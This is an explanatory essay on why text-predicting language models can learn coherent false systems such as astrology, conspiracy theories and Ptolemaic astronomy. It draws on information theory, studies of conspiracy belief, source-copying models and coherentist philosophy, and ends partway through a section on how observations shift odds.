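# How Language Models Learn Coherent False Belief Systems Such as Pseudoscience and Conspiracy Theories

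## Astrology, conspiracy theories and superseded science as bodies of text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way, one token at a time. Developers train the model on a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. For each token in the collection, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of that token given the text before it. This step doesn't check whether sentences are true. The collection includes both physics textbooks and horoscopes, and accurate predictions count equally in both.

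So models learn from falsehoods too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical analysis of why models confidently state falsehoods, treats errors and half-truths in the training text as inevitable, and adds that a model would make some errors even if its training text were flawless. Many of the falsehoods in training text are isolated, such as a wrong date or a misremembered name. But astrology, conspiracy theories and superseded scientific theories each consist of many false claims that fit together, and people have written about all of them at length.

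### Random and systematic errors

When a class of pupils works out 17 × 6, some may slip and write 96, 104 or 112 instead of 102. These are *random errors*, which are false statements that nobody can predict from the question or from other false statements. A pupil who never carries will multiply six by seven to get 42, write down the 2, forget the 4, and end up with 62. Asked for 28 × 3, the same pupil will write 64 instead of 84. These are *systematic errors*, which a rule produces, so anyone who has worked out the rule can predict the next one.

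In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) created the same contrast in prose by corrupting Wikipedia paragraphs in two ways. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same type, so Paris might become Lima in one paragraph and Oslo in the next. The other changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The paragraphs in the second version are just as wrong, but they agree with each other about where things happened.

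A *coherent false system* is a set of false claims that support one another and that a few shared assumptions or rules can generate. A *contact point* is a question on which such a system conflicts with well-established knowledge. Real systems differ considerably in how they generate their claims and how many contact points they have.

### Rules, hidden agents and old astronomy

Astrology is a system of rules with its own vocabulary of signs, houses and aspects. An astrologer takes the date, time and place of a birth, works out where the Sun, Moon and planets stood, and looks up the meaning assigned to each position. Mars stands for drive and the tenth house for career, so Mars in the tenth house suggests someone who is pushy at work. Because the rules can be combined, a practised astrologer can interpret a chart that nobody has drawn before. The planetary positions in the chart are usually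 correct, since they come from ordinary astronomy, and the false part is what the astrologer infers from them.

Much of this vocabulary has no counterpart in science. No astronomy textbook discusses whether Venus rules Libra, so that claim collides with nothing directly. But there are contact points:

- Does the moment of birth shape a person's temperament? Astrologers hold that it does, and psychologists have found no such effect.
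- Does anything happen on Earth when Mercury appears to move backwards? Astrologers expect garbled messages and delayed trains. For astronomers the backward motion is an effect of watching one moving planet from another.
- Where is the Sun on 5 April? In Aries, for a Western astrologer; in front of the constellation Pisces, for an astronomer. Astrologers have a reply, which is that their signs are equal divisions measured from the spring equinox and no longer match the constellations of the same names. On that reading much of the conflict is about words.

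*Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) defines a conspiracy theory as a proposed plot by powerful people or organisations who work together in secret towards some usually sinister goal. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs*, a study of climate-related theories, uses a broader definition that requires only secret coordination towards an outcome of public interest. Under either definition, a conspiracy theory can be true. Wood and colleagues point out that the suspicion that President Nixon was involved in the Watergate burglary began as a conspiracy theory and turned out to be right. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations between people and an AI about conspiracy theories, a web-searching language model rated the theories that 1,290 participants supplied. It rated 70.2% of them false or mostly false, 19.1% mixed and 7.5% plausible or mostly true;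 the rest were too vague to check. Those are one model's verdicts, but they are a reason not to treat "conspiracy theory" and "falsehood" as synonyms, and to count only the false theories as part of a coherent false system.

Conspiracy theories conflict with mainstream sources on nearly every subject, because each theory opposes an official account, such as whether astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, whether childhood vaccines cause autism, or why the climate is warming. They also have a standard way of handling contrary evidence. *CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025), a collection of annotated excerpts from conspiracy articles, describes how writers treat such evidence as further proof of the plot, reasoning that the stronger it is, the harder the plotters must be working. One excerpt applies this reasoning to vaccine studies. In another, the writer accurately quotes a rise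 in carbon dioxide from 280 to 400 parts per million but mocks concern about the climate, dismissing what scientists conclude from the figure.

Superseded science is different from both because competent people once had good reasons to accept it. In the second century Ptolemy, who also wrote a standard handbook of astrology, put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. In his model, each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. He fitted the sizes and speeds of these circles to observations, and the model predicted planetary positions well enough for astronomers to rely on it for about fourteen centuries. Its prediction of where Mars will be next month will be close to the modern one.

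Ptolemy's astronomy conflicts with what is now known on other points, most obviously whether the Earth moves. It also keeps Venus on the near side of the Sun, where it could never look almost full from Earth, but Galileo's telescope showed an almost full Venus in 1610. The Moon shows that a theory can predict one quantity well while getting a closely related one badly wrong. Ptolemy's model predicts the Moon's position well, but it brings the Moon nearly twice as close at some times as at others, so the Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide. Its apparent width actually varies by about 14%, and anyone could have noticed the mismatch without a telescope.

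### How coherent is conspiracy belief?

Ptolemy's system is mathematical and gives one position for Mars on any given night. Astrologers share most of their rules but split into schools over others, such as how to divide the sky into houses. It is much less clear whether the parts of conspiracy theories fit together, and psychologists have argued about this for more than a decade.

Wood and colleagues studied belief in conspiracy theories that contradict each other. They asked 137 British psychology students to rate 17 conspiracy claims on a scale from 1 to 7, including five about the death of Princess Diana. Students who believed more strongly that Diana had faked her own death also tended to believe more strongly that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her, with a correlation of 0.25 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between belief in a faked death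 and belief in murder by rogue British agents was 0.15, which was not statistically significant. In a second study, 102 students rated claims about Osama bin Laden. Belief that he was dead before the American raid on his compound correlated at 0.21 with belief that he was still alive.

The second study also asked the students how strongly they suspected the American government of hiding something about the raid. Once the researchers took that suspicion into account, the link between belief in the two theories disappeared. They concluded that conspiracy theories draw their support from a more general belief that the authorities are deceiving the public, rather than directly from each other.

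In the Diana result, though, the average rating for the faked death was 1.52 out of 7, so hardly anyone in the sample believed it. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) bases its reply on this kind of pattern. A person who thinks that Diana died in a car accident will strongly disagree both that she was murdered and that she faked her death. If a sample is full of such people, the two answers will correlate even if nobody holds contradictory beliefs.

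To test this, they ran four preregistered studies in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, with 7,641 adults and 28 sets of incompatible theories, and also asked whether each participant accepted the official account. Beliefs in incompatible theories correlated at 0.40 across all participants and at 0.43 among those who accepted the official account. Among those who rejected it, whose beliefs are at issue, the correlation was −0.13, and it fell to −0.25 where the two theories disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive. There were exceptions, such as a correlation of 0.33 between the beliefs that the climate is not changing and that it is changing for natural reasons, among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, but the flagrant contradictions mostly disappeared. Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory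 Conspiracy Theories?*, had already found something similar with 252 participants in Serbia. Correlations were positive for theories that probably exclude each other, and absent or negative for theories that necessarily do.

The newest study again finds incoherence among people inclined to conspiracy theories. In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) argue that correlations are the wrong tool because they describe a sample and not a person. They instead convert each rating into a probability between 0 and 1. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive explanations cannot add up to more than 1, so anyone whose converted ratings exceed that total counts as incoherent. They applied this method to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants, including van Prooijen's, and estimate that the chance of at least one such incoherence is 3% for the people least inclined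 to conspiracy theories and 91% for those most inclined.

The 91% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because "agree" on a five-point scale is converted to a probability of 0.75 and the midpoint to 0.5. A person who leans towards one theory and is undecided about its rival therefore already counts as incoherent, since the two probabilities add up to more than 1. The second study is more convincing because it needed no conversion: 469 Americans gave explicit probabilities for explanations of invented events. When both explanations were plots, the totals of more conspiracy-minded participants exceeded 1 more often, and by more. There was no reliable difference when both were innocent accidents. It seems that believers give too much credence to rival plots, though they seldom hold that a man is both dead and alive.

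Language models learn from documents rather than from questionnaires, so evidence about the texts themselves is more relevant. *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews* (Miani, Hills and Bangerter, 2022) compared 23,937 conspiracy pages with 72,806 other pages on the same subjects. The pages came from searches for 39 themes, such as the 9/11 attacks or Diana's death, and contained about 88 million words from 150 websites. The average conspiracy page matched 1.29 of these themes, compared with 1.07 for the average other page, and the themes that appeared together formed a denser network in the conspiracy pages.

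Individual conspiracy pages were less cohesive than the other texts. Neighbouring paragraphs overlapped less in meaning, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. But conspiracy pages shared more vocabulary with one another than other pages did, by almost a full standard deviation, even though the researchers left out comparisons between pages on the same theme or from the same website. Pages on topics as different as vaccines and the Moon landing use much of the same language.

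These measurements cover only words and topics, so they cannot detect whether a page contradicts itself or another page. Some of the differences are also small (the one for networks of automatically extracted topics explains only 2 to 3% of the variation). Bates and colleagues had two people read 59 conspiracy articles and mark the passages that showed any of six typical traits. Extreme suspicion of official accounts and the assumption of evil motives were the most frequent, while open contradiction was among the rarest. So a single article tends not to contradict itself openly, though its readers may go on to combine contradictory claims.

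Conspiracy theories consistently reject the official account, so a reader who has seen ten of them can predict that the eleventh will too. Their claims about what happened instead are much harder to predict. Some theories say the secret service killed Diana, others say business rivals did, and others say she is still alive. In the terms used above, the rejection is a systematic error, while the replacement story is closer to a random one.

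### Separation and contact

A model trained on all this text might learn each system as a set of systematic errors and keep it separate from mainstream claims, so that it can continue a horoscope in the style of horoscopes and an astronomy textbook in the style of textbooks. One question is whether models achieve this separation. Another is what happens at contact points, where a system contradicts mainstream claims. Training and reasoning may both exert *consistency pressure*, which is whatever makes a model favour answers that fit the other things it has learned. At a contact point, this pressure could lead the model to reject the false system, leave the system intact, or weaken the model's knowledge of the established fact.

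An optimistic view is that truth has an advantage over falsehood because true statements describe the same world and so agree with one another, while errors can differ in endless ways. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on a version of this view. It proposes an AI system that would store "this author claimed X" in place of X, and then estimate separately whether X is true. It assumes that facts will tend to be better explanations than falsehoods, because one fact can account for what many sources say in many contexts, but says this assumption still needs testing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that improve a model's accuracy without outside feedback by searching for the set of answers that best predict one another. Its theory predicts success when the trained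 model already closely approximates the source of the right answers. A model that has also learned large bodies of organised falsehood may not meet that condition.

The optimistic view is reasonable for scattered mistakes. If half the class gets 17 × 6 right and the other half slips at random, 102 will stand out from a spread of wrong answers. But if the other half never carries, 62 turns up as often as 102, and the pupils who write it also agree with each other about every other sum. Krestnikov concludes that training should fail to filter out a coherent false system, since a model can predict its errors from the question and so learns them easily. Neither counting answers nor cross-checking them within the system will expose it. The system can still be exposed where it meets outside claims and evidence, but each of the three kinds of text has some protection there. Astrologers make few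 claims that a scientist would bother to answer, conspiracy writers have ready explanations for contrary evidence, and Ptolemy gets most of the planetary positions nearly right.

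## What it costs a text predictor to learn random and systematic errors

In information theory, bits measure how much harder random errors are to predict than systematic ones. Training a language model means reducing the total number of bits it needs to predict its training text.

### Surprise measured in bits

If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1 takes no bits, one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, uses the model's probabilities to compress text into a file. The file's length is the sum of the bits for all the tokens, plus a bit or two. Training minimises this same sum.

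This sum leaves out the bits needed to state how to predict. *Description length* includes them, because it is the number of bits needed to state a theory and then encode the data with its help. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One string repeats 0001, and a one-line program prints it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly about as long as the string, because the program has to contain the string. Many data sets lie in between. For a table of how long objects took to fall from various heights, a short description states the law of falling bodies and then lists the small deviations from it. This is a *two-part code*, with length L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the theory, D is the data and L counts bits. The minimum description length principle is to pick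 the theory that makes this total smallest.

A short description doesn't guarantee that a model can predict the data, though. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that good next-token predictors and good compressors are interchangeable to within 2 bits, provided that the compressor keeps texts in dictionary order. Most cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they are right, the equivalence fails without the ordering condition, and some data would compress perfectly even though no efficient predictor could predict it. For example, a false system whose answers were generated by a cipher would have a short description, but no practical model could distinguish those answers from random ones. Astrology's rules can be learned, since people learn them from books.

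### A thousand questions, two sources of answers

Krestnikov applies the two-part code to a corpus in which a correct theory T₁ and a false theory T₂ both supply answers. The total has four terms:

L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(sources) + L(answers given sources)

The first two state the theories. The third records which theory produced each answer, and the fourth covers whatever that theory does not determine about the answer.

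Suppose a coin toss decides which theory answers each of 1,000 questions, and the correct theory takes 200 bits to state. Recording which theory gave each answer takes 1 bit per answer, or 1,000 bits. The 500 or so correct answers need no further bits, because the correct theory determines them.

Now suppose the false answers are random errors, each drawn from 16 equally likely ones. Each false answer takes another 4 bits to encode, which adds 2,000 bits for 500 of them. The false "theory" is only an instruction to pick any of the 16, which takes almost no bits to state, so the total is about 3,200 bits. If a single false rule produces the wrong answers instead, the learner needs 200 bits for the rule but no longer needs the extra 4 bits per false answer. The total falls to 200 + 200 + 1,000 = 1,400 bits.

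The false rule takes 200 bits to encode and saves that many after 50 false answers. With more answers than that, learning the rule improves compression, and there is no compression gain from discarding it. The learner also has to encode a theory only once, however many answers follow from it. A false system ten times as elaborate would need 500 answers to save as many bits as it takes to encode, and the web contains far more than 500 horoscopes.

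The 200 bits are invented, and the real figure for a neural network is hard to estimate because, as Grünwald points out, the same theory can be long in one code and short in another. Counting the network's weights doesn't help much. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but including the model itself brings the total to about 14 times the original.

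*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a *prequential code*, which encodes each answer using a model trained only on the earlier answers. This measures the information in a theory without anyone having to write the theory down, by counting the extra bits needed while the model is still learning. For example, a false rule contains 200 bits if the model takes about 50 false answers to learn it, with 4 extra bits for each answer.

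### Why the best predictor copies the frequencies

The two-part code gives the encoded length of the whole corpus, but not the probability the model should assign to the correct answer. The model has no information about the coin flip before each answer. Let q be the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Under the false rule, half of the answers take −log₂ q bits each and the other half take −log₂(1 − q). The average is lowest, at 1 bit, when q is 0.5. A model that favored the correct theory by setting q to 0.9 would average 1.74 bits.

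With random errors, both averages rise by 2 bits, to 3 and 3.74, because half of the answers take 4 more bits to encode. Favouring the truth still adds 0.74 bits per answer. An ideal predictor therefore uses *frequency matching* in both cases, giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the training text, with no preference for the true one.

What differs is how the false half of the probability divides up. Sixteen random errors get about 0.03 each, so the correct answer, at 0.5, towers over every rival. A single false rule keeps its half in one piece and ties with the truth. The contrast is starker when 80% of the answers are false:

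| False answers | Kind of error | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of each false answer | Bits for 1,000 answers, theories excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 random errors | 0.5 | 0.03 | 3,000 |
| 50% | one false rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 16 random errors | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3,922 |
| 80% | one false rule | 0.2 | 0.8 | 722 |

When four out of five answers are false but the errors are random, the correct answer is still the most probable one. It would remain so until its share of the text fell below one in seventeen. When the errors all follow a single rule, the correct answer stops being the most probable as soon as its share drops below half. With four out of five answers false, a chatbot that always printed its most probable answer would therefore always be right if the errors were random and always wrong if they followed one rule. A chatbot that drew its answers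 in proportion to their probabilities would be right one time in five in both cases.

A common test of whether training favours truth is *pair accuracy*, which is how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one sampled wrong answer. A pure frequency matcher gets a perfect score in the first and third rows of the table without favouring truth. Krestnikov therefore proposes the *aggregate share*, which divides the probability of the correct answer by the summed probability of it and every wrong answer the error process could produce. Frequency matching gives an aggregate share of 0.5 when the corpus contains as many wrong answers as correct ones, however many forms the errors take. With K random errors per correct answer, it gives 1/(K + 1), or 0.2 when K is 4.

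*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple argument about how closely base models, which are trained only to predict text, match the frequencies in their training data. The argument considers all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability. If scaling those probabilities up or down together would lower the model's average loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. So at a minimum, these texts have the same total probability in the model as in the training distribution.

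That is weaker than matching the frequency of each answer. But OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which the paper reprints, are consistent with the general picture. The base model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence matched how often it was right, and calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. The paper adds that later training reduces some of the errors that base models copy from their training text, including conspiracy theories.

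Krestnikov also originally expected training to favour the truth more strongly the longer the false theory took to state, but experiments on trained models did not support this. An ideal frequency matcher wouldn't show this effect, because the length of a rule doesn't change how often its answers occur. However, when the errors were random, some of the trained models gave the correct answer slightly more often than it occurred in the training data, so real training isn't pure frequency matching.

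### Paying for the source once per document

In the example, a coin flip picks the source of each answer independently, so encoding the sources takes 1,000 bits. Statements on a web page aren't independent, because someone who claims on one line that the Moon landing was a hoax is unlikely to be careful about facts on the next. If the 1,000 answers came in 100 documents of ten, each with a single source, the first answer in a document would reveal its source, and encoding the sources would take only 100 bits.

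In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call the underlying assumption, that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. They tested it on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 71,000 event mentions as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice that. The rate of false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than it would by chance.

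This is weak evidence about false claims. The labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so an accurate report that a dam did not burst contains a "certainly false" event. The clustering may show only that some articles are about things that did not happen. Miani, Hills and Bangerter found that conspiracy pages share vocabulary even across unrelated subjects, which is more relevant because a model could use that vocabulary to recognise the source.

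If the hypothesis holds, a model gains by tracking whether a document is truthful. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the size of this gain for miniature documents with two questions and two answers. With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, the procedure draws each answer at random from a list of A possible attributes, which includes the correct one.

A model that ignores the document's truthfulness should give the second correct answer a probability of α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A, and each wrong answer β = (1 − ρ)/A. Its average cost is

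−α log₂ α − (A − 1) β log₂ β.

A model that knows the document is truthful predicts the answer with certainty and incurs no cost. If it knows the document is random, it can only spread its probability evenly, at a cost of log₂ A. Averaged over documents, that comes to (1 − ρ) log₂ A. As A grows, the difference between the two averages approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This quantity, the binary entropy, is the average number of bits needed to record the flip of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. The saving is therefore the length of one entry in the "sources" term of the two-part code. It peaks at 1 bit when ρ = 0.5 and falls to about 0.08 bits when 99% of documents are truthful. With few attributes the saving is a little smaller, because a random draw is sometimes correct (at ρ = 0.5 it is 0.83 bits for 16 attributes and 0.99 for 512).

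To benefit from this, the model must recognise that a document is untruthful, which it can do only by comparing the first answer with what it has already learned or by picking up on style. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "truth" here means only the answer that the training text gives most often.

### When the falsehoods follow a rule of their own

Ravfogel and colleagues used uniform noise for simplicity and note that real falsehoods are not uniform. Their calculation extends easily to a coherent false system, but the extension below is not in their paper.

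If a second fixed mapping replaces the random draws, an untruthful document always gives the same wrong answer to the same question. A model that does not condition on the source assigns probability ρ to the correct answer and 1 − ρ to the false one, for an average loss of H₂(ρ). A model that conditions on the source predicts each document's answer with certainty, so its loss is zero. The reduction in loss is again H₂(ρ), but it is now exact and holds for any number of attributes.

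Replacing random errors with a false rule changes the loss that remains after the model has identified the source. With random errors, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5, an average of 4.5 bits per answer remains, all of it from untruthful documents. With a false rule, none remains, because a model that recognises an astrologer can give the astrologer's answer with full confidence, while one that recognises a random liar can at best become unsure.

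The second mapping also removes a clue about which source is right. When errors are random, the truthful documents are the predictable ones, and a learner could in principle identify them by their predictability. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change the calculation when there are two fixed mappings. If 80% of the text were false, the false rule would even count as the truth under the thin definition above.

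Real systems agree with established knowledge on many questions. If they disagree on only one question in ten, knowing the source improves prediction, on average, a tenth as much per answer as it would if they disagreed on every question. The other nine answers don't help to identify the source. For example, a follower of either Ptolemy or Copernicus could have written a page that gives the position of Mars next month. Other questions arise only inside one system, which makes the source easier to identify. If a page asks what Venus in Libra means for a marriage, the question is enough to identify its source.

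In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment close to the case of two fixed mappings. They invented arithmetic operators and gave each one a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each training line contained an agent's name followed by that agent's answer. Some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others used it at most 20% of the time.

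After training a small model on these lines, Joshi and colleagues tested it on agents whose answers for one operator it had never seen. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, and the false answer in 79% to 96%. They recovered the answers to unrelated operations in less than 50% of cases. So the model appears to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent.

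The choice worked only because some agents were reliable on every operator. In a variant where each fully observed agent was right about a different pair of operators, the model gave false answers for the most truthful newcomer, because the most similar agent it had seen was wrong about the operator being tested. The set-up also made the task easier by tagging every agent with a name, while real text rarely identifies its sources so clearly.

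### Where a contradiction costs something

In the training text, astrologers write that the moment of birth shapes temperament, and psychologists write that it doesn't. A model that predicts both groups correctly has made no mistake, and no term in the training loss compares an astrologer's page with a psychologist's. As long as the page shows who is writing, the model can retain both contradictory answers. Prediction alone forces it to reconcile them only where cues to the writer's identity are missing or where a document mixes the two belief systems.

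An ideal learner might store one system as a list of changes to the other. For Krestnikov's swapped Wikipedia paragraphs, it would store the true facts plus a short list of replacements, such as Japan for France. Similarly, someone who says the Moon landing was staged keeps the date, the crew and the rocket. Damaging the model's knowledge of the facts would then make the false version harder to predict too. This applies to an ideal compressor, but in a real network both systems share the same weights, and training on one may disturb the other in ways that counting bits doesn't cover.

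A web address is the closest thing most real text has to a label naming its source, and several studies have put one in front of each training document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that domain names such as en.wikipedia.org made training more data-efficient, while the ending of the address alone did much worse. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared addresses with quality scores and labels for topic and format, and only the address made text easier to predict from the start of training. A model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tasks that an ordinary model reached with 100 billion.

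*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) is less encouraging, noting that such labels don't reliably lower the training loss. In its own experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt. Plausibly, most pages reveal their source within a few lines, so a label adds little after that, and a model that always gets the label gains less from learning subtler cues. A web address identifies a source without showing whether it is reliable, so these results concern how well models tell speakers apart and don't settle whether models can tell which speakers to trust.

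When a page gives no cue about which belief system it reflects, as with a bare quiz question about birth dates and temperament, the model must still produce a single set of probabilities. Its average prediction error is lowest when those probabilities match the mixture of answers found on similar pages. This mixture weights each system by how often it appears, regardless of which is right.

Documents that mix true and false claims are harder to predict. A sceptic may quote a horoscope before criticising it, so the model has to track who is speaking from sentence to sentence. A conspiracy writer may correctly quote the rise in carbon dioxide and then dismiss the conclusion drawn from it in the same paragraph. A model that judged the whole document true or false would predict that paragraph badly. Other texts compare two claims, weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion. To predict that conclusion,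 a model has to work out which claim the evidence favours, at least in the author's view, and here consistency between claims does make prediction easier.

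## Inferring truth from what people assert when many of them err together

A model can predict what an astrologer will write next without determining whether astrology is true. To determine that, a reader has to treat the text as testimony and ask what state of the world would lead people to write it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after seeing this evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

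### Ten sources, or one source ten times

When both answers to a yes/no question start out equally likely, a yes from a source that gets such questions right 70% of the time makes the odds on yes 7 to 3, because the source would say yes with probability 0.7 if yes is right and 0.3 if no is right. Each further yes from an equally reliable, independent source multiplies the odds by 7/3. Ten such sources in total give odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

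If nine of the ten copied the first, they would have agreed with it whether it was right or wrong, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 3.

Readers of the web seldom know whether sources are independent or copied, and even a small chance of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that all ten sources were copies, their agreement gives odds of about 12 to 1 that they are right, instead of 4,800 to 1. With a 10% chance, the odds are about 3 to 1. Ten independent sources are all wrong about six times in a million, while ten copies are all wrong 30% of the time, so copying accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk of error.

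Agreement between independent sources is also stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. Olsson (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis's 1946 explanation. A false witness has a vast number of stories to choose from, so two unreliable witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one unless it is true. The same applies to random errors. If a question has 16 possible wrong answers, and all 17 answers start out equally likely, agreement between two independent sources gives odds of 87 to 1 that their answer is right. On a yes/no question, the odds are only 5.4 to 1. When errors follow a single rule, everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer, so having more possible wrong answers no longer strengthens the evidence from agreement. Astrologers also learned their rules from a common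 tradition, so agreement among ten of them is closer to the evidence of one witness than to that of ten independent witnesses.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Teachers suspect copying when two pupils make the same odd mistakes. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) expresses this reasoning in formulas for comparing databases and websites. Let ε be the chance that a source errs on a question, n the number of wrong answers available, and c the share of its answers that a copier copies. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is εc + (1 − c)ε²/n.

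With ε = 0.3, n = 16 and c = 0.8, those probabilities are 0.006 and 0.24, so one shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 43. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.3, because competent sources agree on correct answers even without copying. A disagreement divides the odds by 5.

In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about all five. The third is wrong about three of them, and the fourth and fifth copied from it, so a majority vote gets those three wrong. The third and fourth sources agree on everything, including the three mistakes. With the numbers above, this raises the odds of copying between them about 140,000-fold. The first and second agree on three correct answers and differ on the other two, which lowers the odds of copying between them tenfold.

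But this calculation uses the correct answers. If someone instead treats the majority vote as the truth, the first and second sources appear to share two mistakes, and the odds that one copied the other rise about 99-fold. The odds for the real copiers rise only about fourfold, because everything they share now looks correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that detecting copying and finding the true values each depend on the other. They alternate between the two estimates, which recovers all five employers in this example.

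To get that far, they assume that independent sources are "good", meaning that on every question a source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. Scattered mistakes fit this assumption. So do many false rumours, such as the premature obituary of Steve Jobs that spread across the web, an example from Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues' *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*. Astrologers are not good sources in this sense, because they are more likely to give the false answer when asked whether birth dates shape temperament.

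Without the assumption, two camps' statements may not be enough to determine which camp is more accurate. If the camps contradict each other on every question, their statements are equally consistent with the first being right 95% of the time and the second 5%, or the reverse. Each camp would attribute the agreement among the other's members to shared mistakes.

### Coherence and truth in philosophy

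Philosophers meet the same problem in *coherentism*, the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together. Olsson describes two standard objections. One is that a system's coherence may be no evidence about the world outside it. The other is that equally coherent systems could contradict any given one, and coherence alone gives us no way to choose between them.

*Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out a reply to both from Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book. He held that a system of beliefs must treat some spontaneous beliefs, such as what a person seems to see, as reliable, so that observation can confirm or refute its other claims. BonJour called this the Observation Requirement. Somebody must also hold the system, and it must stay coherent over the long run as new observations come in. BonJour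 saw little reason to expect that several incompatible systems would meet these conditions.

Actual systems of false belief are somewhat hard to reconcile with this reply. People have held astrological beliefs for some two thousand years, and conspiracy theorists regularly take in new evidence and read it as more proof of the plot. BonJour could answer that astrologers' forecasts fail when anyone tests them, which leaves the system with anomalies it cannot explain. That seems right, but then the failed forecasts are the evidence against astrology, and coherence matters only because it connects them to the rest of the system. Hauptli similarly objects that the requirement seems to give observations a special authority that a coherentist isn't supposed to grant. BonJour later abandoned the theory, and by 1999 he called it "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in *Coherentism*).

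Lewis thought that agreement between witnesses counts as evidence only if each has some credibility to begin with, while BonJour thought independence was enough. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, at least on the usual definition of independence. A witness with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten such independent witnesses have a combined ratio of 1¹⁰, which is still 1.

Two later theorems concern numerical measures of coherence, which score a set of claims using only the claims' probabilities. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) found two sets of three claims each, where one set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other is more likely to be true if they are more reliable. A measure has to rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Olsson (2005) reached a similar result with two witnesses who say exactly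 the same thing.

Suppose a crime has 100 equally likely suspects, and two witnesses agree that John did it. In a second such case, two witnesses agree only that the culprit was John, Paul or Mary. Shogenji's well-known coherence measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. The first agreement scores 100 and the second scores 33. Yet if each witness has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, the first story ends up with a probability of 5% and the second with 14%. The first story scores higher on coherence but is less probable because it is more specific.

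Philosophers still dispute how much these theorems prove. Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) argues for limits on what they show about justification, and Olsson's survey cites simulations in which higher coherence usually goes with higher probability. The simulations give some support to relying on coherence in ordinary reasoning, but much less with astrology or conspiracy lore, because the theorems already assume that witnesses are independent and each somewhat credible, and neither assumption is safe there.

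### How far one observation can move the odds

A contact point can correct a shared error if someone can observe which side is right. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.99 under the mainstream view and 0.01 under the false system. Making that observation multiplies the odds in favour of the mainstream view by 99. A reader who started at 4 to 1 in favour of the false system, perhaps because 80% of the text supports it, would then put the odds at about 25 to 1 against it.

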